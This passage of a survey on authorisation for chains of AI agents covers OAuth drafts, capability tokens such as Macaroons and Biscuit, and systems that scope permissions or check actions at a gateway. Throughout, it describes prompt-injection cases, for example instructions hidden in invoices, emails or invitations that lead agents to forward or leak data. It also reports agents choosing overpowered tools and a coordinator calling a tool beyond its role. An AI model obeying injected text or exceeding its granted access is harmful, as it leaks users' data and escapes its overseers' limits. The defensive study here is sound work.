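The IETF draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lets a company disclose all the actors, some of them or only the current one. Each option has a "declared" and a "verified" form. In the verified forms, every actor signs a proof of its own step, and the proofs build on each other. Moving a step from one chain to another should therefore be harder than with separately signed records.

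Kumar, by contrast, adds no new fields. The authorisation server must enforce narrower scopes and earlier expiry, tie each token to the receiving agent's key, and list the actors in nested "act" fields. This is easier to adopt, but the store still can't see what each agent passed on. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes extending the *OAuth Actor Profile* with optional receipts for earlier steps.

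*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for combining Liu and colleagues' chain with other standards. It makes detailed policies the main form of permission and scopes optional. This weakens the chain's strictest check, because a store is required to compare scopes but only recommended to compare policies.

All the proposals in the table are individual drafts, which lapse after six months unless their authors renew them:

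| Draft | What the token shows about earlier steps | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness | Optional receipts | October 29, 2026 |
| Raut | Number of steps, first agent and current agent | November 23, 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | A signed record of each delegation | December 8, 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | All, some or none of the earlier actors, with or without signed proofs | December 17, 2026 |
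| Kumar | Nested "act" fields only | March 3, 2027 |

The OAuth working group's own draft on identity chaining, which covers requests that cross from one trust domain to another, is further along. The page for *IETF Last Call Review of draft-ietf-oauth-identity-chaining-15* (Hallam-Baker, 2026) shows that the draft had gone through several last-call reviews and reached version 17 by July 2026. But the draft does not specify how to represent the information that one domain passes to the next, one of the gaps that Liu and colleagues want their chain to fill.

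## Credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen

Under token exchange, the coordinator has to contact the authorisation server each time it gives a reader a narrower permission. Several kinds of token avoid this step by letting the coordinator add restrictions to its own token and pass on the result, with no way for the reader to remove them. Researchers first developed this idea for a single shared computer, and these tokens extend it to networks.

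### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). A capability names a resource, such as a file, and carries the right to use it in certain ways. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. A program refers to a capability by its position in the list, so it can't invent one.

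In the access matrix, an access control list stores a column (everyone who may open folder 7), and a capability list stores a row (everything reader 7 may open). An invoice store with an access control list has to identify the caller and look them up. With capabilities, it only has to check that the capability is genuine and covers the request. However, capabilities make it hard to list everyone who has access to folder 7. A lecture from Pomona College lists permission review and revocation among the open problems of capabilities.

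Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident that capabilities would have prevented. A compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the system's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had both the user's authority and its own, and the operating system accepted a write if either allowed it. In a capability system, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler would use that capability to write the output and its own to write the statistics. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

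The same accident could happen with agents. Suppose the company runs a shared text converter that can open all 300 supplier folders. If the converter accepts a file name alone, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make reader 7 name a scan from folder 8, and the converter would open it. If the converter requires a capability for each scan, reader 7 can send only capabilities for scans in folder 7. To compare two receipts, readers 7 and 12 could each send the converter a capability for one of them.

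The problem returns when one capability covers many resources, as Bucci, Caballero and colleagues explain in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. A coordinator with a single token for 40 folders has to name the folder it wants separately from the token. If it takes the name from reader 7's notes, a manipulated note can send it to folder 8, and the token will cover the request. Bucci and colleagues propose that the coordinator first make a capability for the one folder it needs and use that. This helps only if the coordinator chooses the folder before it reads the notes. An agent can also still misuse a capability it properly holds, such as the mail agent's capability to write to the auditor.

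### Macaroons

On a single computer, the operating system protects the list of capabilities, but a token that travels between machines needs built-in protection. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a simple way to provide this, developed largely at Google.

It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. The same key and message always give the same value, but nobody can compute it without the key or work backwards from the value to the key. Suppose the invoice store creates a token called "job-5821" for Maya's 40 folders. It computes the first signature with a root key that only the store knows and gives the token to the coordinator. At 09:02, the coordinator creates reader 7 and adds three restrictions, or caveats. It signs each one using the previous signature as the key:

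```
signature 0 = HMAC(root key,    "job-5821")
signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "supplier = 7")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "operation = read")
signature 3 = HMAC(signature 2, "time < 09:12")
```

The reader receives the token's name, the three caveats and signature 3. To remove the ten-minute limit, it would need signature 2, which it can't work out from signature 3. To change supplier 7 to supplier 8, it would need signature 0. It can add "supplier = 8" at the end, but every caveat has to hold, so the token would then grant no access.

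When the reader presents the token, the store recomputes the chain from the root key and compares the result with signature 3. It then checks the request against each caveat. To delegate one scan, the reader can add the caveat "scan = 3" and give the new token to a converter without contacting anyone. But the limits hold only if the coordinator keeps its own token away from the reader. If signature 0 appears in a log that the reader can open, the reader can build a token for any of the 40 folders.

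A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the coordinator could require a fresh statement from the company's job system that Maya hasn't cancelled the check. The reader would have to get the statement and present it with the token. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation, and suggest using them for revocation, audit and virus scanning. Getting this proof brings back some of the network requests the coordinator wanted to avoid.

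The main weakness of Macaroons is that checking one requires the root key. If the store shared the key with a second service so that it could check tokens, that service could also forge them. Macaroons are also bearer tokens by default, so a thief could use reader 7's token until 09:12. Birgisson and colleagues write that their design's only real advantages over systems such as SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption.

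In a slide presentation, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use Macaroons. The coordinator and the store must also agree on what a restriction such as "supplier = 7" means, as with the proxy certificates of grid computing. Madden shows that Macaroons can instead reuse OAuth's fields for scope, recipient and expiry. When an authorisation server checks a token for the store, it applies the earliest expiry time it finds. Agents can then narrow tokens offline, but the store still has to send them to the server to be checked.

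### Biscuit and UCAN

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with pairs of public and private keys. The issuer signs a first block of permissions together with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder uses that private key to sign another block, which contains a restriction and another new public key. The holder then passes on only the newest private key with the token, so the receiver can add blocks but can't replace earlier ones. Any service that knows the issuer's public key can check the whole token but can't forge one.

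Biscuit expresses restrictions as checks written in Datalog, a small language for logical rules. A check might require that the operation is "read" or that the time is before 09:12. Datalog gives everyone the same way to write conditions, but the store and the coordinator still have to agree on the names of suppliers and operations.

In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), each delegation is a separate token that names the receiver and carries the giver's signature. The tokens form a chain back to the owner of the resource. Unlike a Macaroon, this chain shows who passed authority to whom. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) criticises UCAN because each token contains an encoded copy of the one before, which makes long chains bulky, and because UCAN depends on decentralized identifiers (DIDs), most of which need a blockchain. The second objection is weaker because a DID can be just an encoded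 public key.

### Designs for agents

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) extends Biscuit with what a group of agents needs, including identifiers and rules for sending tokens with MCP calls. The first block of an AIP token sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each later block names the delegator and the recipient, narrows the permissions and must include a reason for the delegation.

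When the coordinator creates a reader, it generates a pair of keys and uses the public key as the reader's identifier. It then adds a block that limits the credential to one folder and a lifetime of a few minutes. All 40 readers get identities this way without anyone registering them. But because the coordinator generated their private keys, it could sign as any of them. Proxy certificates avoid this because each new process generates its own keys.

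Prakash tested AIP on a laptop. A token with five delegations was about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes, depending on the programming language, and checking it took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one agent delegated a task to another. The runs took 2,749 milliseconds on average, and AIP accounted for 2.35 of them.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, though these were only six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two were a delegation beyond the permitted depth and a delegation with an empty reason. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so they could hardly have stopped these. AIP checks only that the reason isn't empty, and would accept a false one.

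AIP's spending limits apply to each token separately. A coordinator with a $5 limit could give each of its 40 readers a $5 limit, and together they could spend $200. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case, in which an agent that may buy one item lets two others buy one each. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which each reserves part of the limit before spending, and a token that a service checks on its own can't provide one.

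*CAPMAS* (2026), by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, builds on Macaroons. According to Zhou and Zhang, it first selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, then uses Macaroons to keep later agents from widening them. The selection step can make mistakes, and the cryptography does not correct them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens", which would use either Macaroons or Biscuit. In its example, a token for a Google Drive server allows only reading, and only in one project folder. Each agent in a chain could restrict the token further. The paper presents this design as an illustration and reports no implementation. It also calls for the system to cancel active tokens along the whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously, which the tokens alone cannot do.

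*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, would bring the idea into OAuth. The authorisation server gives the coordinator a delegation token containing the coordinator's public key. The coordinator can then create subordinate tokens, each containing its parent token, and sign them with its private key. The invoice store checks the server's signature on the delegation token, uses the public key inside it to check the coordinator's signature, and confirms that the subordinate token stays within the delegation token's limits. Alternatively, it can send the subordinate token to the authorisation server to check.

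A number in the delegation token can limit the length of the chain, and each further delegation token must have a smaller number. If the server leaves this number out, the chain has no set limit, though the size of the tokens would usually stop it from growing. Encoding a token inside another adds about a third to its length, so if each token had 600 bytes of its own content, a chain of five would take up about 7.7 kilobytes, close to the usual 8-kilobyte limit on web headers. The draft also has an error in its example with three tokens, where the middle one lacks the public key that the rules require, so a store couldn't verify the last one.

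### Narrowing locally or asking the server

The test of AIP suggests that speed is not a strong argument for local narrowing. Calls to the language model took more than 99.9% of the time, and a 50-millisecond token exchange would have lengthened the job by less than 2%. Prakash didn't compare AIP with a real OAuth server and lists that comparison as future work.

Reliability is a better argument for letting holders narrow their own credentials. If the authorisation server fails at 09:02, the coordinator can still create restricted tokens for all 40 readers, and a store that checks tokens locally can accept them. A coordinator that can easily make a restricted token also has less reason to share its own. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, people increasingly paste an OAuth token into an agent's prompt when a system offers no way to delegate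 further. The agent then impersonates the user.

An advantage of central control is that somebody can see what is happening. Li and colleagues consider it a privacy benefit that the authorisation server receives no information about which services get access or when they use it, but Maya's security team may want that information. They could have the coordinator keep a log, but an attacker who controlled the coordinator could leave entries out. The invoice store can detect a delegation only when an agent uses the token, and a Macaroon shows the restrictions but not who added them.

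The authorisation server can also apply rules that have changed since the job began. If the company bans outside text converters at 09:05, the server can stop issuing tokens to them. A coordinator that creates tokens by itself may not have a record of the ban, and the store will accept those tokens unless someone has updated the store's rules.

Withdrawing access is harder too. If an attacker steals the coordinator's delegation key, Li and colleagues expect that the server may have to revoke the entire delegation token, which would stop all 40 readers. Even then, the revocation won't reach a store that never contacts the server. AIP's first version has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour.

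*AGENTCAP* (2026) combines the two approaches. A policy engine signs each token, and any service with the public key can check the signature without contacting it. Before the agent acts, however, a gateway checks whether someone has revoked the token, how many calls remain, which agent is presenting it and whether the request matches. For a child token, the rule is:

same action, same resource, calls′ ≤ calls, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth

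The marked values belong to the child, and depth is the number of further delegations allowed. Requiring the same resource makes tokens easy to compare, but the coordinator can't turn a token for 40 folders into one for folder 7. The policy engine would have to issue a separate token for each folder first. The gateway also has to be available for every action, so the company loses most of the benefit of working offline. That seems a reasonable trade-off for payments, but it is harder to justify for readers that open one folder for ten minutes.

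### Valid tokens with the wrong limits

The main criticism of all these designs is that cryptography can stop an agent from widening a permission but can't tell whether the permission was right. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the system should have met, which in simplified form is:

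effects the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects the approved policy permits

Verifying a chain of signatures doesn't establish this, because it only compares the tokens with each other. If the coordinator's token contains the permission "may send mail", the mail agent's identical token passes every check.

Caveats can express much tighter limits. The summary already exists when the coordinator creates the mail agent, so the coordinator could add the auditor's address and a fingerprint of the summary to the token. The mail service would then reject a different recipient or an altered summary. Ordinary mail servers can't check these caveats, but the company could put a small program in front of the server that does.

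Someone also has to decide which caveats to add, and a model making that choice could be manipulated into leaving one out. For routine work, the program around the model can avoid this by adding the supplier and the time limit to every reader's token. For less predictable work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may grant to others. An agent that can't judge whether another is trustworthy would have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

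The limits an agent sets for itself are weaker. Li and colleagues describe a case where a service requires more permissions than an agent's current access token grants. If the agent holds a delegation token that covers those permissions, it can create a broader access token without asking the user again. This is convenient, and a thief who steals only the narrow access token still can't widen it. But a manipulated agent can widen its own access up to the limits of the delegation token.

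Even a badly chosen limit has some value, because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Bucci and colleagues make this argument for strict permissions in general, because an agent can't use a permission it lacks, however hard it tries. If the coordinator forgets to restrict reader 7's token, the reader can open 40 folders instead of one, but it still can't open the payroll folder.

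## Deciding which permissions a task needs

A token can carry a limit through any number of agents, but someone has to choose the limit first. For Maya's job, that means turning "check the invoices and send the auditor a summary" into a list of permissions. Her request doesn't specify these permissions, and the coordinator discovers some of them only while it works.

### Different plans need different permissions

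Recall that the coordinator can convert scanned invoices to text on the company's own machines or, with an extra permission to share them, send them to a hosted service. Once the coordinator has chosen the hosted service, it really does need that permission, so a search for unnecessary permissions will find nothing wrong. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies:

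permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions already granted

If there is no such plan, the agent can ask for more access, offer a lesser result or ask the user what she wants.

Two plans can also be impossible to rank. The local program might run on a machine that holds payroll data, while the hosted service would have access to the suppliers' bank details. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the better choice depends on which risk worries the company more. Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping both plans and stating what each would expose.

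Agents left to choose for themselves often pick a more powerful tool than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. According to the paper, this is partly because systems usually enforce permissions when an agent acts and give it no information about them while it plans.

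An agent may also need to explore its environment before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. The coordinator could first list the files in the 40 folders, without opening them, to find out how many are scans. It could then request the access its plan requires.

### Roles and rich authorisation requests

The simplest method is to assign permissions by role, without considering the plan. An administrator decides what an invoice reader might need, and every invoice reader gets those permissions. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) still recommends such role-based controls. They require no judgement from a model, but a role has to cover every task its holders might receive, so the reader for supplier 7 could open all 300 supplier folders. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes keeping the role as an upper limit, letting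 a classifier select the permissions the current task needs, and prohibiting certain combinations. Maya's company could use such a prohibition to prevent any agent from having access to both invoices and outside mail.

OAuth scopes are often as broad as roles. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly chosen apps, and its results suggest that Google's scopes are too coarse, so apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. According to NIST, concern about such scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces a short scope name with a structured description. The request for reader 7 could contain this entry:

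```json
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "locations": ["https://invoices.example.com"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "supplier": 7,
  "issued_from": "2026-10-01",
  "issued_to": "2026-12-31"
}
```

The extension defines the first three fields, and the company defines the rest. The entry prevents the reader from accessing five-year-old invoices, which a scope such as "invoices:read" would allow. The extension lets the company specify a permission precisely, but it doesn't help anyone decide which permission to specify.

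*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes would not solve the problem either. A scope names a kind of action, such as sending mail, whereas a task implies particular actions whose details may come from another service. For example, the mail agent should send the coordinator's newly finished summary to the address listed in the company's directory. The paper's system, PAuth, authorises the specific operations that a task implies. In tests that included AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. This is encouraging, but attackers who know the defence can design new attacks.

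### Calculating permissions from a plan

If the agent submits its plan before acting, software can work out which permissions the plan needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this by optimisation, without a language model. It takes the planned tool calls and a table, drawn from each service's documentation, of the methods that each scope permits. It gives each scope a weight equal to the number of methods it permits, then returns the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call.

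Suppose a mail service has one scope for reading (10 methods), one for sending (2 methods) and one for everything (50 methods). For a plan to read one message and send another, the two narrow scopes allow 12 methods in total and the broad one allows 50, so MiniScope picks the narrow ones. Real services are more complicated because their scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy of scopes.

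The agent starts with no permissions. The user sees the scopes that MiniScope has selected and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope then checks every call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted scopes cover it. It trusts the user's decisions and the services' documentation, but not the agent's model or the data that services return. If an email causes the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request a new scope, which gives the user a chance to notice the change.

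Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, and had five language models choose scopes from the same plans and tables. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20 to 34%. The proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much. Except with Outlook's mail and calendar, they rarely granted too little, which would have blocked the task. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, advertised as read-only, requested access to 50 methods but needed only 32.

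The comparison can't reveal MiniScope's mistakes, because it uses MiniScope's answer as the standard. A scope usually permits more than the planned calls, and MiniScope doesn't stop a manipulated agent from using the extra methods. Its measure of a permission set's size also treats deleting a mailbox like reading a calendar, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. MiniScope also doesn't evaluate the plan, so if the coordinator plans to use the hosted converter, MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for doing so. Zhu and colleagues leave systems with several agents to future work.

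### Rules written by a model

South and colleagues propose translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review and computers can enforce. Language models can do this translation. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a model writes a new set of rules for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, which in the prototype included email addresses, the date, and the names of files and folders. For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what its inputs must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks the agent's commands against these rules. When a user named Alice asked the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the rules let it send mail only from her to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade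 it to delete anything.

The model that writes the rules never reads the emails or files, so an instruction hidden in them can't change the rules. But this protection depends on what the developer chooses as trusted context. If that context included invoice file names chosen by suppliers, a supplier could put an instruction in a file name and the model would read it. The model would also write the rules for reader 7 before anyone had opened the invoice that mentions a credit note, so the rules couldn't allow for that note.

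Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks, such as backing up important files. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some tasks failed under Conseca because it refused a harmless step, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent got stuck. To look for wrongly granted permissions, they planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. Without rules, the agent followed those instructions even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca permitted forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A test with one planted email is too small to estimate how often Conseca wrongly grants permissions.

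Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change during the task. A model writes the first set from the user's request and may propose a new set after a tool returns a result. Because the result could contain an attack, a solver, which is a program that decides logical questions, tests whether:

calls the new rules allow ⊆ calls the old rules allow

New rules take effect at once if they only narrow the existing permissions, but they need approval if they expand them. Suppose the coordinator finds the auditor's address in the company directory. Progent could automatically restrict the coordinator's permission to send mail to that address. When reader 7 finds the reference to the credit note, permission to open the note would be an expansion, so someone would have to approve it.

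Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. Shi and colleagues report completed tasks rather than the number of wrongly refused calls. Most of the permissions wrongly granted on ASB were for malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

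The main tests approved every expansion automatically, so we can learn little about the solver from these figures. They mostly show that the model wrote good rules. The first set of rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist sub-agents, and Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But all seven agents shared one set of rules, so the test didn't show whether a model can choose suitable limits for each sub-agent.

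### Matching the task to the scopes

The authorisation server could also judge whether the requested scopes suit the task if it received the user's request, but it normally receives only the agent's. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a trusted proxy between the user and the agent. The proxy records the user's request and passes it to the server, so the agent can't misrepresent its task. A language model at the server compares the user's request with each tool's name and description, and the server issues a token for the tools that match. The scheme relies on a trustworthy proxy, correct matching by the model and accurate tool descriptions.

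El Helou and colleagues generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools from 12 real MCP servers. They added requests for wrong tools, 80% of them from the same server as the right tool. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged each request:

| Tools needed for the task | Share of needed tools refused | Share of granted tools that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 | 43% | 19% |

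A task usually fails if even one of its tools is missing. When El Helou and colleagues measured false refusals over whole tasks, the rate reached 78% for tasks that needed three tools. A simpler method, which compared tool descriptions by numerical similarity, almost never granted a tool wrongly, but it refused 45% of the needed tools even in single-tool tasks.

Newer models would probably do better. The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. On a public dataset whose tasks spelled out their steps, GPT-4o refused only 14% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. Maya's request is harder because it doesn't mention scans or credit notes. Her readers' tasks would add another difficulty because they come from the coordinator, and a proxy that accurately recorded a manipulated instruction would pass it on. El Helou and colleagues leave chains of agents to future work.

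### Missions

Standards writers have begun to call the goal that Maya gives the coordinator a mission. The AIMS draft defines a mission as the task or objective that an agent pursues, usually expressed in ordinary language. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the mission into permissions before the agent requests access, but the draft doesn't cover that translation. They don't explain the omission there, but two reasons are easy to infer. The draft combines existing standards, and none existed for this step. The right translation also depends on the company, and they decline to standardise access policies in general because these vary so much with local risks and rules.

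McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, tries to fill the gap. In one example, an agent submits the goal "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500", together with the system it needs, some limits and an expiry date. The authorisation server derives two rich authorisation entries, one allowing the agent to read invoices issued in the third quarter and the other allowing it to write journal entries of up to $500. The agent may delegate the reading to other AI agents, up to two levels deep, but not the writing. A person approves these entries, and the goal itself grants no permissions. Each later token must stay within an approved entry and can tighten its limits but not drop them.

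McGuinness standardises the form of the permissions but lets each server derive them under its own policy, so two companies could derive different permissions from the same mission. If the agent proposes specific permissions and the server only narrows them, the same proposal and policy must always produce the same permissions. A server may instead generate permissions from free text, perhaps with a model, but then it can't guarantee the same result each time. McGuinness recommends narrowing where companies need their systems to work together.

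For open-ended tasks, the draft recommends setting conditions instead of listing files. Maya's mission could cover all documents from the last quarter that belong to her 40 suppliers or their sister companies. It would then cover the credit note before anyone knew the note existed, but it would also cover many documents that the job doesn't need.

### Asking Maya

When no rule covers a request, a person can decide. Suppose the coordinator shows Maya an "Allow" button and she clicks it. The authorisation server has only the coordinator's word for this. A faulty or compromised coordinator could report a click that never happened, or show her one action and request another. Kasselman and colleagues therefore don't accept the click itself as authorisation. The authorisation server has to issue a grant that others can verify, and for this they suggest a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel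 Authentication (CIBA):

1. The coordinator tells the authorisation server what access it wants and whose approval it needs.
2. The server sends a notification to an app on Maya's phone.
3. Maya approves or refuses in the app.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token to the coordinator.

The coordinator never handles the user's login and can't invent her answer. However, CIBA assumes that the client starts the exchange. Kasselman and colleagues write that this fits poorly when confirmation is needed partway through a job, and that it may need further design work.

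Agents that ask for permission too often could also train people to click "allow" without looking, and the approval would then be poor evidence that anyone had made a decision. If each of the 781 agents in the earlier example asked Maya once and she took ten seconds to answer, she would spend about 2.2 hours approving requests. NIST compares the likely result of frequent requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends login prompts to that person's phone until they approve one without looking.

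Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope. Between 18 and 60% of requests required confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user had to confirm about a quarter as often as they would have if each method needed separate approval. A language model played that user, so the simulation measures how often an agent would interrupt people, not how carefully they would answer.

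Progent's approach could save more time. Only 6% of its rule updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions. If each of the 781 agents proposed one update and the same share were expansions, Maya would get about 47 requests, which would take her eight minutes. But an attacker could raise the number of requests by planting text that makes agents seek more permissions.

Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Maya could approve "one reader per supplier, each limited to that supplier's folder" once instead of answering 40 nearly identical questions, and she would be more likely to read a single request.

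### Who should set a sub-agent's scope

The parent agent has the best information about the work it is handing over. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to choose the tools and files for each sub-agent. In one example, the parent had to check a disputed boundary change and created three sub-agents to examine satellite images, survey data and the legal definition. The trained model gave each sub-agent much narrower access than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. But hostile text in one sub-agent's notes could lead the parent to give the next sub-agent too much access.

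The authorisation server doesn't have to read the invoices, but when it decides which of the parent's permissions to give the new agent, it has to rely mostly on the coordinator's description of that agent.

A separate policy service can hold more information about the task and the company. OpenFGA's *Task based authorization* describes how to treat each task as a principal with its own permissions. The application then checks separately whether the user and the task have access. The service could also hold the company's definitions of broader and narrower permissions, which Ibrahim and Li point out are specific to each field. If the service uses a model for difficult cases, it needs a safe response when the model fails. The scope checker in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several agents, treats such a failure as uncertainty rather than permission.

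*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divides the decision between the parent agent and the host program that runs the agents. Before a coding agent has seen any project files or tool output, the host uses a prediction of the necessary permissions to set a ceiling for the whole task. Whenever the parent later creates a sub-agent, it proposes a grant that must fit under this ceiling. The host sets the parent's own working permissions separately, so Maya's coordinator could pass on permission to email the auditor without being able to send mail itself.

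The ceiling for Maya's job would be access to 40 suppliers' folders and one message to the auditor. If the sister company were one of those suppliers, the coordinator could create a reader for the credit note without asking her. Otherwise, it would have to ask. A malicious invoice could also cause the coordinator to create a reader without asking, but no agent in the job could open the payroll folder.

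## Checking actions when permitted steps add up to harm

Agents that stay under the ceiling on Maya's job can still do harm, for example by putting the suppliers' bank details in the message to the auditor. To prevent this, the company has to check requests while the job is running, sometimes considering several together.

### How a gateway stops a request

In a zero trust system, security engineers call the component that evaluates requests the policy decision point, and the one that can block them the policy enforcement point. When reader 7 wants to open a scan, a typical sequence is:

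1. The reader's model returns text that names a tool and a file.
2. The program around the model sends the call to a gateway, which is the enforcement point.
3. The gateway passes the reader's identity, the delegation chain, the file and the job's history to the decision point.
4. The decision point answers "allow" or "deny", or requires a person's approval first.
5. The gateway records the decision and either forwards the call to the invoice store or refuses it.

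The decision point's answer must apply only to the call it evaluated. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a message to the auditor and then change the recipient. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) prevents this with an approval token that contains a fingerprint of the action, its target and its inputs. The token works once, and only in the session it was made for. The gateway also refuses every action if it can't reach its record store. On an idle laptop, the median check took about 0.05 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

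A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", so the instruction is not an enforcement point. In an example from *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), a coordinator may hand an invoice to a clerk agent, but only the clerk may use the tool that registers it. When the coordinator proposed calling the tool itself, the runtime blocked the call. The test used scripted decisions instead of a live model, so it shows that the runtime can block such a call but doesn't measure how often a model would attempt one.

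### What each checkpoint can see

A company can put the enforcement point in several places, and each has a blind spot:

| Where the check happens | What it can check | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, its inputs and often the task | Calls that take another route, and side effects inside the tool |
| Network request | The destination, the operation and the token | Why the agent sent the request |
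| Operating system | The files, processes and connections a program uses | Whether an email or payment serves the user's task |
| Resource | The exact file or account and the caller's permissions | Earlier steps, and often everyone in the chain except the caller |

Surapani and colleagues note that a check close to the model has more information about the task than a check close to the resource, but is easier to bypass. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the text of one invitation tells the assistant to send private data to an outside address. A check on the mail tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but not that the request came from the invitation. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the program that coordinates the agents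 could distinguish this message from one the user asked for if it recorded where each piece of text came from. But if a sub-agent called the mail service directly, only a check at the service could stop it.

Network checks can also miss traffic. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) warns that filters for ordinary web requests stop working when a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic. Operating system checks can restrict the files and network connections available to an agent's code, and Luo and Leon-Garcia give Sandlock and Nvidia's OpenShell as examples. Such a restriction could keep reader 7 from accessing the coordinator's keys whatever its model outputs, but it couldn't check the quality of reader 7's summary.

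An agent can also get something other than what the check approved. If reader 7 asks for "latest-invoice" and someone changes which file that name points to after the check, the reader opens a file that nobody approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual file before the decision and confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same file.

### Prompt injection and valid rights

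Prompt injection works because a language model can't reliably tell its instructions from the material it reads. The hostile text can come directly from the user, or indirectly from an outsider who puts it in an invoice, email or web page that the agent will read later. Surapani and colleagues add that such text can remain in an agent's long-term memory, where a later session may treat it as trusted background.

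Authentication doesn't help, because the request really comes from reader 7. If the reader is allowed to do what it asks, it becomes a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of whoever wrote the invoice. Surapani and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a way around authorisation. They think the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment, not on how clever the injected text is.

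Developers can train models to give users' instructions priority over text in documents, or mark outside text as untrusted. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop all of them. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

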